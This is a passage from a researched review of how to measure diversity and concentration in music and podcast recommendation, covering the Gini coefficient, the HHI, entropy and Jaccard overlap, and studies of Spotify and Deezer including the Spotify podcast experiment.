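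Analysts often measure concentration among only the most popular items. Holtz and colleagues, for example, drew Lorenz curves for the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts in each experimental group and for the 200 most-followed. If we keep only the top three of the five artists, the Gini drops from 0.40 to 0.27 because the remaining artists are closer in popularity. The HHI rises from 0.325 to 0.43 because each remaining artist now has a larger share of a smaller total.

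A cut-off can also hide a change in concentration or reverse its apparent direction. Suppose five artists start with 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 plays, and a recommender moves the bottom two artists' plays to the middle two, leaving 40, 30, 30, 0 and 0. The Gini rises from 0.28 to 0.44 across all five artists but falls from 0.17 to 0.07 across the top three.

When the Gini measures exposure, a score of 0 may be impossible. Recommending 10 songs to each of 100 users fills 1,000 places. If the catalogue has 10,000 songs, at least 9,000 are never recommended, and even the most even allocation has a Gini of 0.90. A Gini of 0.92 would then be close to the most even result possible, but in a catalogue of 50 songs it would mean severe inequality. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023) work out such limits for several measures in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*.

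Gini formulas also vary. With n items, the ordinary Gini cannot exceed (n − 1)/n, so some researchers rescale it to have a maximum of 1. *Alleviating the recommendation bias via rank aggregation* (2020) rescales it this way and then subtracts the result from 1, so that a higher score means more equal. With that formula, the ten-artist catalogue scores 0.22 instead of 0.70.

Coverage, a cruder measure, is the share of the catalogue that the recommender shows to anyone. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) points out that an item recommended once counts as much as one recommended often, so coverage can be high while most items get almost no exposure. The paper calls coverage "aggregate diversity", a phrase that Holtz and colleagues use for differences between listeners.

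### When the summaries disagree

If one service's Lorenz curve lies above another's all the way along, and both have the same number of items, the Gini and the HHI will agree about which is more concentrated. When the curves cross, the answer depends on the measure. Here is the original service beside another with the same number of artists and plays:

| | Service X | Service Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plays per artist | 50, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 |
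| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| HHI | 0.325 | 0.30 |
| Share of the top artist | 50% | 40% |
| Share of the top two | 70% | 70% |
| Share of the bottom two | 15% | 10% |

The most popular artist has a larger share of listening on Service X than on Service Y, and the least popular artists have a smaller share on Y than on X. The Gini coefficient is the same for both services because these differences offset each other. Someone worried about the dominance of superstars would still prefer Y, while someone worried about struggling musicians would prefer X.

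Top shares, such as the percentage of plays that go to the top 1% of artists, are the easiest figures to understand. But each describes only one point on the curve, and the table shows how much the choice of point matters. Top shares also depend on the size of the catalogue. On Service X, the top 20% of artists is one artist with half the plays. After the service adds five unplayed artists, the top 20% is two artists with 70% of the plays.

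Another approach is to rank the items by plays and fit a straight line to the logarithm of plays against the logarithm of rank. A slope of −1 means that plays halve whenever the rank number doubles, so the 20th item has half as many as the 10th. A steeper slope means that plays fall away faster. To compare two experimental groups, analysts fit both lines in a single regression:

ln(plays + 1) = a + b ln(rank) + c T + d T ln(rank)

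T is 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group, so d is the difference between the two slopes. Holtz and colleagues borrowed this method from Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester's work on the long tail. Their slopes were −1.05 for popular podcasts and −0.99 for personalised ones, which means the 20th podcast had about 48% of the 10th podcast's streams in the first group and 50% in the second.

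The regression has the same problem with unplayed items. The slope for the five artists is −1.2, but adding five unplayed artists changes it to −2.0. The line explained nearly 99% of the variation in the podcast data, which is less impressive than it looks because ranking items by plays guarantees that the points slope downward.

### A real curve of exposure

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, drew a Lorenz curve for a model that the music service Deezer built to continue playlists. They trained it on 980,000 playlists that American Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017. They gave it the first one to ten songs from each of 10,000 other playlists and recorded what it recommended next.

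About 80% of the recommendations went to 10% of the artists, for a Gini coefficient of 0.87. These figures measure exposure, not plays. No listener received the recommendations, so nobody could skip them or search for something else. The study also combined one company's model with another's old playlists, so it does not reproduce what either service recommends today.

Some of the concentration was already in the playlists, where nearly half of the tracks appeared only once. The model, which a large service has used, added to it through popularity bias. It typically recommended songs that were in about 2% of the training playlists 1.8 times as often as that frequency would imply, while many rare songs got no recommendations.

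Baumann and Mendler-Dünner compare their curve with a Rolling Stone report that 90% of streams go to 1% of artists, and infer that actual listening is even more unequal than their curve shows. That may be true, but the two catalogues differ. The playlist data include only artists whom somebody had put on a playlist, whereas a count of all the artists on a streaming service includes many with almost no audience.

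### Which items gained

The Lorenz curve and every figure calculated from it would stay the same if the artist with 50 plays and the artist with 5 swapped places. A recommender could therefore replace every star on a service with an unknown musician without changing the Gini. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated a less extreme case, in which fans added one new song to their playlists at carefully chosen positions. With as few as 60 playlists, the fans could get the model to recommend the song at a rate up to 25 times its frequency in the training data. That could matter a great deal to the musician, but one song among so many would barely alter the Gini.

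To see which items gain, analysts have to sort items into fixed sets before comparing plays. In the Netflix experiment, Aridor and colleagues ranked titles by their combined plays in the treatment and control groups. They labelled the top 5% superstars, the next 45% the middle tail and the bottom 50% the long tail, then compared how each user's viewing divided among these sets. If they had ranked titles separately for each group, they would only have compared top shares again.

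Aridor and colleagues could not use rankings from before the test, because titles constantly join and leave Netflix. But with rankings from during the test, the new recommender helps to determine which titles count as superstars. They checked that the two groups' own rankings put nearly all titles in the same sets, and they repeated the analysis with the control group's ranking alone. Using only that ranking introduces a different bias, because a title that did well in the control group partly by luck will tend to do less well in the treatment group, which looks like a loss for superstars. With millions of viewers, luck should matter little for the biggest titles.

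It also helps to count listeners, not just plays. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation with Last.fm data, the most popular artists gained plays because their existing listeners played them more often, but they gained almost no new listeners. In the Amazon simulation, the top products did gain new buyers. The two results would look alike in a Gini coefficient based on total plays or purchases, but more people converged on the same items only in the Amazon simulation.

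### How different listeners are from each other

To compare listeners, Holtz and colleagues represent each one as a list of shares, such as 70% comedy and 30% news. They average these lists over everyone who streamed a podcast and use cosine similarity to measure how far each listener is from the average. If gⱼ is listener j's list, ḡ is the average list and n is the number of listeners, their measure of intragroup diversity is:

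ID = (1/n) × the sum over all listeners of [1 − cos(gⱼ, ḡ)]²

In the example with four listeners and four items, each listener at first plays a different item. The average listener's plays are split equally among the four items, each listener's cosine similarity with that average is 0.5, and ID is 0.25. Once every listener splits their plays equally between A and B, they all match the average and ID is 0.

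Holtz and colleagues report scores of 0.710 for the control group and 0.753 for the treatment group, but with 13 podcast categories, the formula cannot give more than about 0.72. (The average cosine is always at least the length of the average list, which for 13 categories is at least 1/√13, or 0.28. Squaring can only lower the result.) Their calculation must therefore have differed from the formula as printed. The comparison between the groups may still be sound if they calculated both scores the same way, but it is unclear what a 6% difference means.

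Short logs also exaggerate differences between people. Suppose everybody likes two genres equally and each person has played one podcast. Half of the logs then contain only the first genre and half only the second, so ID is 0.09, whereas with long logs it would approach 0. Podcast newcomers are badly affected by both this bias and the one that makes individuals look narrow, because those who streamed anything in the experiment averaged only about 1.6 streams in the control group and 1.5 in the treatment group.

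The Jaccard index compares listeners two at a time. It is the number of items both have played divided by the number at least one of them has played, so it is 0 for two people with nothing in common and 1 for two who have played the same items. Barlacchi and colleagues average it over all pairs of users. In the four-listener example, the average goes from 0 to 1.

Jaccard overlap can rise merely because people play more songs. If everybody picks 10 different songs at random from a catalogue of 100, two people will have one in common on average, out of 19 that either has played, an overlap of about 0.05. If each picks 50, they will have 25 in common out of 75, or 0.33. Overlap has risen more than sixfold, although nobody's taste has changed and nobody is following anyone else. A recommender could easily appear to homogenise people just because it gets them to play more songs.

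Differences in how many songs people play also distort the index. If one person has played 10 songs and another 100, their overlap cannot exceed 0.1, even if the heavier listener has played all 10 of the lighter listener's songs. The index also ignores how often people play each song, so a track that somebody tried once and disliked counts as much as their favourite.

One remedy is to sample the same number of different items from each person. Another is to compare the overlap with what random picks of the same size would produce. Whichever recommender they simulate, Barlacchi and colleagues give each simulated user as many plays as the real person had. This removes part of the problem, but users can still spread those plays over more or fewer artists. Their Last.fm and Amazon scores are not comparable. The Last.fm simulation has 366 users and 9,254 artists, while the Amazon one has 1,021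 users and 1,448 products, so chance overlap is much lower on Last.fm.

### How the three outcomes fit together

Individual diversity, difference between listeners and catalogue concentration don't have to rise and fall together, but some combinations of changes are impossible. Shannon entropy can be used to show why. Averaging each listener's shares across items, with equal weight for every listener, gives a pooled distribution. Its entropy is high when listening as a whole is spread evenly over the catalogue.

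Let p be one listener's share for an item and q the pool's share for it. A standard measure of how far that listener is from the pool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p ln(p/q) over all items. It is 0 if the listener's shares match the pool's. Since ln(p/q) = ln p − ln q, the divergence splits into two sums:

divergence = (sum of p ln p) − (sum of p ln q)

The first sum is minus the listener's own entropy. Now average over all listeners. The average of p for each item is q, by definition, so the second sum becomes the sum of q ln q, which is minus the pool's entropy. Rearranging gives:

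entropy of the pool = average individual entropy + average divergence from the pool

In the four-listener example, each person plays a single, different item before the recommender is introduced, so individual entropy is 0. Each item makes up a quarter of the pool, so the pool's entropy is ln 4 = 0 + ln 4, and all the variety comes from differences between people. Afterwards everybody plays A and B equally, so the pool's entropy falls to ln 2 = ln 2 + 0, and all the remaining variety is within each person. Raising e to the power of each term turns the sum into a product of effective numbers. The pool has 4 items before the change (1 item per person × 4 distinct listeners) and 2 items after it (2 items per person × 1 distinct listener).

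The same example in reverse shows that individual listening can narrow while listening across the catalogue becomes less concentrated. Suppose four people all play A and B from a popularity list, and personalised recommendations then send each person to a different item. Average individual entropy falls by ln 2, or 0.69, but average divergence rises by ln 4, or 1.39, so the pool's entropy rises by 0.69. Each person now hears one item instead of two, while the number of items heard across the group rises from two to four. The pool's entropy rises whenever differences between people grow by more than individual variety shrinks.

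The equation also implies that if individuals become narrower and more alike, the pool must become more concentrated. If individuals broaden while the pool becomes more concentrated, they must have become more alike. Barlacchi and colleagues discuss this second pattern under its common name, the "diversity paradox", although it involves no mathematical contradiction.

*Universality of preference behaviors in online music-listener bipartite networks* (2022) applies similar reasoning to music. It compares the diversity of a demographic group's combined listening with the average diversity of each member's listening, and treats the gap as a sign of how much the members differ.

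*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) makes a similar distinction using variances. In its simulation, each item's genre is a number on a line. The average variance of each user's genres measures individual diversity, and the variance of the users' average genres measures the difference between them. Because every user consumes the same number of items, the two add up to the variance of all users' consumption combined. Compared with no recommendations, recommenders based on past consumption greatly reduced the differences between users but hardly changed how varied each user's consumption was. This result does not fit the trade-off assumed in earlier simulations, in which escaping a filter bubble meant becoming more like everyone else.

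The entropy equation holds only if all three terms use the same categories. Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity and between-listener difference across 13 podcast categories but concentration across individual shows, so their figures cannot be used in it directly.

The weights have to match too. Heavy listeners influence a service's total plays more than light listeners do. If one person plays A 97 times and three others play B, C and D respectively, once each, the equal-weight pool is even and has an HHI of 0.25. Counted by plays, A has 97% and the HHI is 0.94. The equation still holds for total plays if each listener's entropy and divergence are weighted by how much they listen, but it then mostly describes the heaviest listeners.

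### Uncertainty for a whole group

Individual entropy has a value for each user, so an analyst can use the spread of those values to judge how much the average might vary by chance. A Gini coefficient has only one value per experimental group, so researchers usually estimate its uncertainty by recalculating it on altered versions of the data.

In a bootstrap, the analyst draws users at random from the group, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the group. Some users appear several times and others not at all. The analyst calculates the sample's Gini and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The range of the middle 95% of results is an approximate 95% confidence interval. For a difference between treatment and control, the analyst resamples both groups each time and records the difference between their Ginis.

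Resampling should use the units that the experiment assigned to conditions. Resampling individual plays would treat one fan's 50 plays as 50 independent observations and make the interval far too narrow. In the Spotify experiment, the right unit was a bucket of users. Spotify had sorted its users into 10,000 permanent buckets and assigned whole buckets to each condition, so people in the same bucket had also been through the same earlier experiments. Holtz and colleagues therefore resampled the 94 control buckets and 86 treatment buckets, which gave them 180 independent units from about 850,000 people.

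A jackknife leaves out one unit at a time and recalculates the measure from the rest. If leaving out any single unit barely changes the result, the estimate is precise. With n units, the squared standard error is (n − 1)/n times the sum of the squared deviations of these n results from their average. Aridor and colleagues used a jackknife for the HHI on Netflix. The HHI suits the method because removing a unit only requires subtracting its plays from the totals.

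Neither method works well for songs with very few listeners. A bootstrap sample has about a 37% chance of leaving out any given listener, and a song that only that person played is then missing too. Bootstrap samples therefore contain fewer different songs than the original group, so listening looks more concentrated when measured over a fixed catalogue.

Differences in group size or activity can also distort the comparison, because the group with fewer plays looks more concentrated even if tastes are identical. Suppose 1,000 songs are equally popular and people choose among them at random. After 1,000 plays, some songs will have three or four plays and over a third will have none, giving a Gini of about 0.52. After 100,000 plays, the Gini will be about 0.06. The HHI has the same bias. If its true value is 0.001, it will average 0.002 after 1,000 independent plays and 0.00101 after 100,000.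 A confidence interval does not correct for this bias, but rarefaction to an equal number of plays makes the groups comparable.

In the podcast experiment, the treatment group had fewer users than the control group but about 17% more streams, which by itself would make its listening look slightly less concentrated. A higher proportion of its users also streamed something, and ID includes only those users. Holtz and colleagues argue that the difference in ID is still a causal effect, because the recommendations change who takes up podcasts. That is a fair description of the audience as a whole, but ID could rise because personalised recommendations attracted newcomers with unusual tastes, even if the people who would have listened anyway became no less alike.

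## What listening records show, and why they cannot settle the cause

Streaming services record which songs people play and how they reached each one, so researchers can compare the music people pick for themselves with the music a service picks for them. Anderson and colleagues did this for Spotify in 2020, using about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million premium subscribers over the first 28 days of July 2019. They excluded users of the free version from this comparison because its limits on skipping and choosing songs affect what people play.

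### Organic and programmed listening on Spotify

Anderson and colleagues divided plays into organic and programmed. Organic plays came from a search, the listener's own collection or another user's playlist. Programmed plays came from personalised playlists such as Discover Weekly, from radio stations that software builds around a song, or from curated playlists. They then gave each subscriber a separate generalist-specialist score for each type. For the vast majority of subscribers, programmed listening was less varied than organic listening.

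This comparison does not isolate the effect of algorithms. Human editors choose the songs for some curated playlists, and a playlist of folk ballads is narrow whoever compiles it. Algorithms also affect organic listening, because they rank search results and because users' own playlists can include songs they first heard through a recommendation.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the number of plays. Most people probably have fewer programmed plays than organic ones, and listening tends to look narrower when there are fewer plays to measure. Anderson and colleagues controlled for the number of plays in several other analyses but describe no such adjustment for this comparison.

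People may also use recommendations and their own selections for different purposes. Someone might play Spotify's running playlist at the gym and their own albums at home. The running songs would all be similar, but so would the songs on a gym playlist they made themselves. Anderson and colleagues raise a version of this explanation, in which people use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want to explore. Comparing each subscriber with themselves rules out the explanation that the gap arises just because people who like recommendations have narrower tastes, but the gap could still arise if the same person wants different things at different times.

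Narrow recommendations can still broaden a person's listening overall. Suppose someone picks 50 rock songs and 50 jazz songs, and a recommender adds 50 electronic ones. The effective number of genres is two for their organic listening, one for their programmed listening, and three for both combined. To find the recommender's effect on individual diversity, we would have to compare everything this person played with everything they would have played without the recommender, which no log contains.

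At least one later paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025), cites the study as evidence of a much stronger result, that Discover Weekly reduced genre diversity by 12% over six months. Anderson and colleagues report no such figure and did not measure the effect of Discover Weekly separately.

### Listeners whose range changed

Anderson and colleagues also compared people whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 with people whose listening became less varied. In July 2019, those whose listening had broadened got more of their plays from their own collections and playlists, and fewer from radio, editorial playlists and charts. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people broaden their listening by shifting away from algorithmic recommendations.

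Their chart doesn't quite show that, because it compares the two groups' plays at the end of the year, not how each group's plays changed during it. The people who broadened may have used fewer recommendations all along. Chance also plays a part, because a score based on one month of listening is noisy. Someone who happened to choose most of their own music in July 2019 would probably score as more varied that month, and could count as having broadened even if their usual habits hadn't changed.

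More varied listeners were also more likely to keep a premium subscription or, if they used the free version, to start paying for one. Among the least active premium subscribers in July 2018, the share of the narrowest listeners who had left a year later was 30 percentage points above the average for all subscribers, compared with 5 points above for the most varied. Among highly active subscribers, the narrowest were 3 points above the average and the most varied 7 points below it. Among the most active users of the free version, the most varied listeners went on to pay for a subscription at a rate 38 points above average, compared with 3 points for the narrowest.

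These differences are large, but Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that keen music lovers may be more likely both to listen to varied music and to stay with the service. If so, a recommender that pushed people towards variety would not necessarily keep them subscribed for longer.

### A randomised test that did not measure variety

The same paper includes a randomised experiment, which is easy to mistake for evidence that recommendations narrow listening. It ran for a week on 540,000 users of the free version who played any of seven "All Out" playlists, each devoted to a decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. For each playlist, software picked 70 to 100 songs from a pool of more than 400. Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of three ways of ranking the songs:

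- **Popularity** put the most popular songs first.
- **Relevance** put first the songs whose vectors were most similar to the average of the user's past listening.
- **A learned model** used a neural network trained to predict whether the user would play a song to the end.

Ranking by relevance instead of popularity increased the number of songs played by 26% for specialists and 10% for generalists. Skips also rose, by 3% for specialists and 5% for generalists. The learned model increased plays by less than 2% over relevance for both groups, but cut specialists' skips by about 10%.

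Anderson and colleagues did not report whether anyone's listening became more or less varied. They wrote that the causal question was very hard to test, partly because "diverse" listening can be anything from well curated to completely random.

The experiment makes one rival explanation more plausible: self-selection, in which people sort themselves into the groups that a researcher later compares. If personalised ranking works better for people with narrow tastes, those people have more reason to use it. Heavy users of recommendations would then tend to listen more narrowly than other people even if recommendations had never changed anybody's listening.

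### Algorithms and editors on Deezer

Villermet and colleagues studied French Deezer subscribers and separated the two kinds of recommendation that Spotify's programmed category combines. They counted a play as algorithmic if software chose the song, as in Deezer's personalised Flow stream, and as editorial if Deezer's staff chose it. Of about 51 million plays in 2019, 79% were organic, 14% algorithmic and 7% editorial.

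They also divided artists into four groups with roughly equal total plays, ranging from 73 artists in the most popular group to 166,869 in the least popular. Algorithms accounted for 9% of plays in the top group and between 15% and 18% in the others. Editors accounted for 8% of plays in the two more popular groups and 5% in the two less popular ones. So algorithmic listening leaned away from stars and editorial listening leaned towards them, broadly regardless of how much people used recommendations. An analysis that combined the two would partly hide both patterns.

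Most subscribers used recommendations very little. Villermet and colleagues sorted them into four types, though they note that the types have no sharp boundaries. The largest type, 62% of subscribers, typically chose 94% of their plays themselves. Another 19% mostly chose for themselves but got nearly a quarter of their plays from algorithms. Only 11% relied mainly on algorithms, and 8% made heavy use of editors' playlists.

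The people who chose nearly everything themselves repeated songs the most. Their ratio of different songs to plays, calculated separately for each hour of the day, averaged 0.28, compared with 0.38 to 0.41 for the other three types. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Spotify result, because the two studies measured different things. Someone who plays only unfamiliar death metal hardly ever repeats a song, but their listening is very narrow as measured by the generalist-specialist score.

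Villermet and colleagues also compared subscribers with French radio stations, an older kind of recommender. Most stations repeated songs far more than subscribers did, with ratios below 0.10, but the eclectic public stations France Musique and FIP repeated less than any type of subscriber. Subscribers were near the middle of the stations' range in the popularity of the artists they played. The comparison somewhat overstates the repetition that radio listeners hear, since few people listen to one station all day.

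None of this shows how recommendations affect what people listen to. Someone who already likes obscure artists may choose Flow because the editors' playlists are full of hits. Villermet and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and argue that the link between recommendations and variety depends so much on the user that "filter niches" would be a better name than "filter bubbles".

### What playlists contain

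A more recent study of playlists suggests the opposite. In *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?*, Malik and Morrow (2026) describe research they carried out at the University of Melbourne in February 2025, funded by the Victorian Music Development Office. They analysed 2.27 million tracks and 5,000 Spotify playlists from seven English-speaking countries, some editorial and others what they call AI-mediated. The AI playlists drew on only a quarter as many different tracks as the editorial ones, and in every country they closely resembled the American AI playlists.

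This audit measured exposure, so it cannot show that Australians' listening narrowed. The number of different tracks also depends on the number and length of the playlists, and Malik and Morrow do not give the number of playlists of each kind. Even if the AI playlists were as repetitive as they seem, a listener who previously heard only a few favourite albums might broaden their listening by playing one of these playlists.

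Malik and Morrow also argue that AI playlists favour established artists, and that this feeds back into later recommendations. They report that established artists made 77% of the American tracks in the sample but only 22% of the Australian ones. Those figures describe the music from each country, so they do not show how often an algorithm recommends a little-known artist compared with a famous one. The feedback loop is an inference, because the research covered a single month.

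Shakespeare and Roth combined records of what Deezer users did with a survey of what they wanted. Users commonly said they wanted a balance of new and familiar music, but they played less new music than the algorithm recommended. Where that happens, an audit of recommendations alone would overstate how much new music people play.

The same gap exists in news. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examines recommendation logs in which the largest category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. Clicks were less varied partly because each person opened far fewer articles than they saw.

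### People who start streaming

People join a streaming service on a particular date, so researchers can compare their listening before and after. In *Changing Their Tune*, Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018) used records from a service that logs what its users play on many apps and devices, including iTunes and Windows Media Player. Between May 2014 and August 2015, 507 of the people they followed started using Spotify, while 1,471 never used it.

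Future adopters already played more music than non-adopters, and more of it was by stars. To deal with this, Datta and colleagues used matching, which pairs each adopter with a similar person who did not adopt. They estimated everyone's probability of joining Spotify from their age, region and previous listening, then found 448 pairs with similar probabilities whose records covered the same weeks.

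Datta and colleagues then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters. Suppose adopters go from 30 artists a week to 42, while their matches go from 30 to 32. The estimated effect is 12 − 2 = 10 artists a week. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a good summer for new albums. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody joined. As a check, they pretended that each adopter had joined halfway through the adopter's pre-Spotify records, and found no significant effect on any measure.

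The estimated effects of actually joining were large:

| Change in weekly listening on all platforms | First two weeks | Up to about six months | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays | +132% | +63% | +49% |
| Different artists | +62% | +31% | +32% |
| Different songs | +49% | +30% | +31% |
| Different genres | +43% | +23% | +22% |

(The figures for artists, songs and genres cover only weeks in which the person played something.)

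The extra plays alone would raise the other three counts, so the HHI of each person's plays across artists is better evidence that listening broadened. It was 0.20 before adoption and fell by about 0.035 in the long run. For someone with 190 independent plays a week, roughly the sample average, a 49% increase in plays would by itself lower the index by only about 0.001. This effect would be larger in weeks with little listening, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

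In the long run, new artists also rose from 15% to about 18% of the artists people heard. People were somewhat less likely to play new artists more than once, perhaps because it cost them nothing to try music they turned out not to like.

These are effects of joining Spotify, which changes much more than recommendations. Someone who buys music pays for each new song or album, while a streaming subscriber can try another artist at no extra cost. Datta and colleagues think this change in price is a major cause of the extra variety, although they say recommendations may matter too. Discover Weekly cannot have contributed much, because it launched on 20 July 2015 and the records end on 1 August. The results were also similar when they excluded the final weeks, which came after Spotify had improved its recommendations. The study is good evidence that streaming broadened these people's listening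 compared with owning music, but it provides very little evidence about today's recommenders.

People may also join Spotify just as their interest in music is growing. Datta and colleagues got similar results when they compared early adopters with people who joined later. This makes it less likely that the effect only reflects the type of person who joins, but it doesn't rule out an effect of when they join.

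The sample was also unusual, with an average age of about 22 and three times as many men as women. Users of a logging service may have different tastes from the general public. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024) compared French users in LFM-2b, a dataset of Last.fm listening, with French users of Deezer. The Deezer users played more French music and more recent releases.

A more recent study of a broader population found an association in the same direction. Coavoux and Aussant (2025), in *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, used 2018 survey data from France to match people who used streaming platforms with similar people who did not. The users' consumption of music, films and television was more varied, and the difference was much larger for television. Coavoux and Aussant present this as evidence against the filter bubble. But they compared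 streaming with not streaming, so recommendations could still have narrowed consumption and offset part of a larger gain from cheap access to a huge catalogue. They suggest that the effect may mainly come from changes in cultural markets.

### Whether new subscribers become more alike

Knox and Datta used the same kind of before-and-after comparison to measure whether pairs of people listened to more similar music after joining Spotify. An early version of the study, *The Impact of Music Streaming on the Similarity of Listening Behavior* (2017), reported that joining made people's listening less similar. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reported that joining made it more similar, but attributed this to everyone playing a larger set of music. When Knox and Datta adjusted for that, similarity fell.

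An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose two people each play 10 artists out of a possible 100 and have four in common. Their overlap is 4 of the 16 artists they play between them, or 0.25, while random choices would give about 0.05. They then join Spotify, and each plays 20 artists, with nine in common. Their overlap rises to 9 out of 31, or 0.29. Random choices would now give about 0.11, so their listening is more similar than before but closer to what chance would produce.

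The unadjusted figure rose, and it is the relevant one for judging whether people have less music in common. The adjusted figure, which fell, is better evidence about whether Spotify steers everyone to the same artists.

The latest version, Knox and Datta's *Platform-Guided Consumption Similarity* (2023), puts more weight on steering. It examines whether Spotify makes people's listening more alike by concentrating it on promoted artists. *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, a short research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, which published that version, concludes that algorithms do appear to make people's listening more alike and to favour promoted artists, but that streaming also expands listening and leaves aggregate diversity largely unchanged. Because the main conclusion has changed between versions, relying heavily on any one of them would be unwise. All of them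 also estimate the effect of joining Spotify as a whole, which includes the effect of variety becoming cheaper.

### Other reasons listening changes

People's listening also changes for reasons unrelated to the service they use. Kim, Askin and Evans (2024), in *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration*, studied more than 100 million plays by tens of thousands of listeners in different countries. People's tastes became more varied when they visited new places, and also during COVID-19 lockdowns. Someone who relies on a personalised stream during their commute, then explores new music while travelling, would appear to have broadened their listening by giving up recommendations.

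Listening breadth also varies with where people live and how old they are. Lee, Jacoby and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations*, analysed four weeks of listening in March 2023 by 2.5 million Deezer users in France, Brazil and Germany. On average, people in more populated areas listened more broadly, with correlations across areas of 0.65 in France and just over 0.3 in the other two countries. Breadth peaked in the late twenties in all three countries. If young city dwellers use recommendations more or less than other people do, anyone who simply compares users with non-users would mistake part of these differences for an effect of the recommender.

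Friends recommend music as well. *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected* (Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg, 2025) examines how artists spread between Spotify users who follow each other's public playlists. According to Linköping University (2025), people were more likely to take up artists from users with similar tastes, but users with less similar tastes exposed them to more artists they didn't know. Anderson and colleagues count plays from other users' playlists as organic, so some of the variety in organic listening may come from other people's recommendations.

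A researcher can adjust for age, city and past listening, but not for factors the log does not record, such as a mood or a friend's suggestion. Random assignment balances both kinds of factor across groups on average, so Holtz and colleagues could use it to estimate the effect of personalised recommendations directly, though for podcasts instead of music.

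## The Spotify podcast experiment

In April 2019, Spotify began showing some of its music listeners a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" and tested two ways of choosing the ten podcasts on it. Holtz and colleagues, from Spotify and MIT, used the test to measure how personalised recommendations affect variety. They presented the results at a conference on economics and computation in July 2020. The experiment changed only the podcasts on this shelf, so it provides no direct evidence about music.

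### Ten podcasts on one shelf

The test ran from 18 April to 2 May and included 852,937 premium subscribers in 17 countries. None had ever streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify, and all opened the Home screen during the test. The podcast shelf was second from the top for everyone. The control group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their own gender, age group and country. The treatment group saw ten that a neural network picked for each person, based on their music listening and the same demographic details.

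Nazari, Charbuillet and colleagues describe the network in *Recommending Podcasts for Cold-Start Users Based on Music Listening and Taste* (2020). They trained it on data from 17 million Spotify users who already followed at least one podcast, so that it could learn which podcasts went with which artists and genres. It might recommend a podcast of weekly sermons to a fan of Christian worship music, and *The Joe Budden Podcast* to a rap fan. When they tested it on other podcast followers, 17% of its first suggestions were podcasts that the person actually followed, compared with 10% for the demographic popularity list.

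Spotify chose each person's ten recommended podcasts before the test and did not update them, so the recommendations could not respond to what people played. The shelf also disappeared as soon as someone streamed or followed any podcast. For most people, then, the experiment tested how they chose their first podcast.

### Why whole buckets matter

Spotify assigned whole buckets of users, not individuals, to the treatment or control group. It sorted users into buckets by running each username through a hash function, which turns a name into a number that looks random but is always the same for that name. Schultzberg, Kjellin and Rydberg (2020) explain in *Statistical Properties of Exclusive and Non-exclusive Online Randomized Experiments using Bucket Reuse* why buckets suit a company with several hundred million users and hundreds of simultaneous experiments. Checking a separate record of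 every user's assignments whenever the app loads would be slow and unreliable, while a list of buckets is small enough to keep in memory.

People in a bucket shared a history of earlier tests, which could make their responses to this one similar. If an earlier test had promoted podcasts heavily to one bucket, people there who still hadn't tried one by April 2019 would probably be less interested in podcasts than people in other buckets who hadn't tried one. Outcomes within a bucket would then be correlated, and 4,700 people from the same bucket would provide less information than 4,700 people assigned individually.

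Holtz and colleagues therefore clustered their standard errors by bucket to allow for this correlation when calculating how much the results could vary by chance. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that researchers should base the decision to cluster on a study's design, and that assigning groups instead of individuals is one design that requires it. In a textbook approximation, the variance of the estimated effect is about 1 + ρm times what it would be if people were assigned separately, where m is the number of people per bucket and ρ is the correlation between bucket-mates. Here m is about 4,740, so a correlation of only 0.001 would make the standard error 2.4 times as large.

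The real correlation seems to have been smaller. The treatment raised the number of people who streamed a podcast by 36.3%, give or take 3.0 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the margin would have been 2.0 to 2.4 points if Spotify had assigned each user separately. In the newer design that Schultzberg and colleagues describe, buckets determine only who enters an experiment, and a second random draw assigns each person to a group.

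Treatment buckets averaged 4,714 users and control buckets 4,761, a total shortfall of about 4,000 people, which is too large to be chance. Holtz and colleagues suspect that the neural network failed to produce recommendations for some users. The shortfall hardly affects the main result for streaming. Even if none of the missing people would have streamed anything, including them would only lower the treatment group's streaming rate from 6.5% to 6.4%.

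### The main results

| Outcome | Popular podcasts | Personalised podcasts | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who streamed a podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36.3% (±3.0) |
| Podcast streams per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +28.9% (±3.8) |
| Average category entropy, streamers only | 0.620 | 0.549 | −11.5% (±1.1) |
| Average category entropy, all users | 0.047 | 0.057 | +21.2% (±2.9) |
| Intragroup diversity | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6.0% (5.5 to 6.4) |
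| Gini coefficient, top 1,000 podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 | −0.050 (−0.061 to −0.037) |

Personalised recommendations got more people to try podcasts, though over 93% of the treatment group still streamed none. Those who did stream played a narrower mix of categories than streamers in the control group, and their listening differed more from one person to the next. Total plays were also less concentrated on the most popular shows. Holtz and colleagues call the combination of more listening and less individual variety an "engagement-diversity trade-off". They note that an earlier experiment in online retail found roughly the opposite effects on variety.

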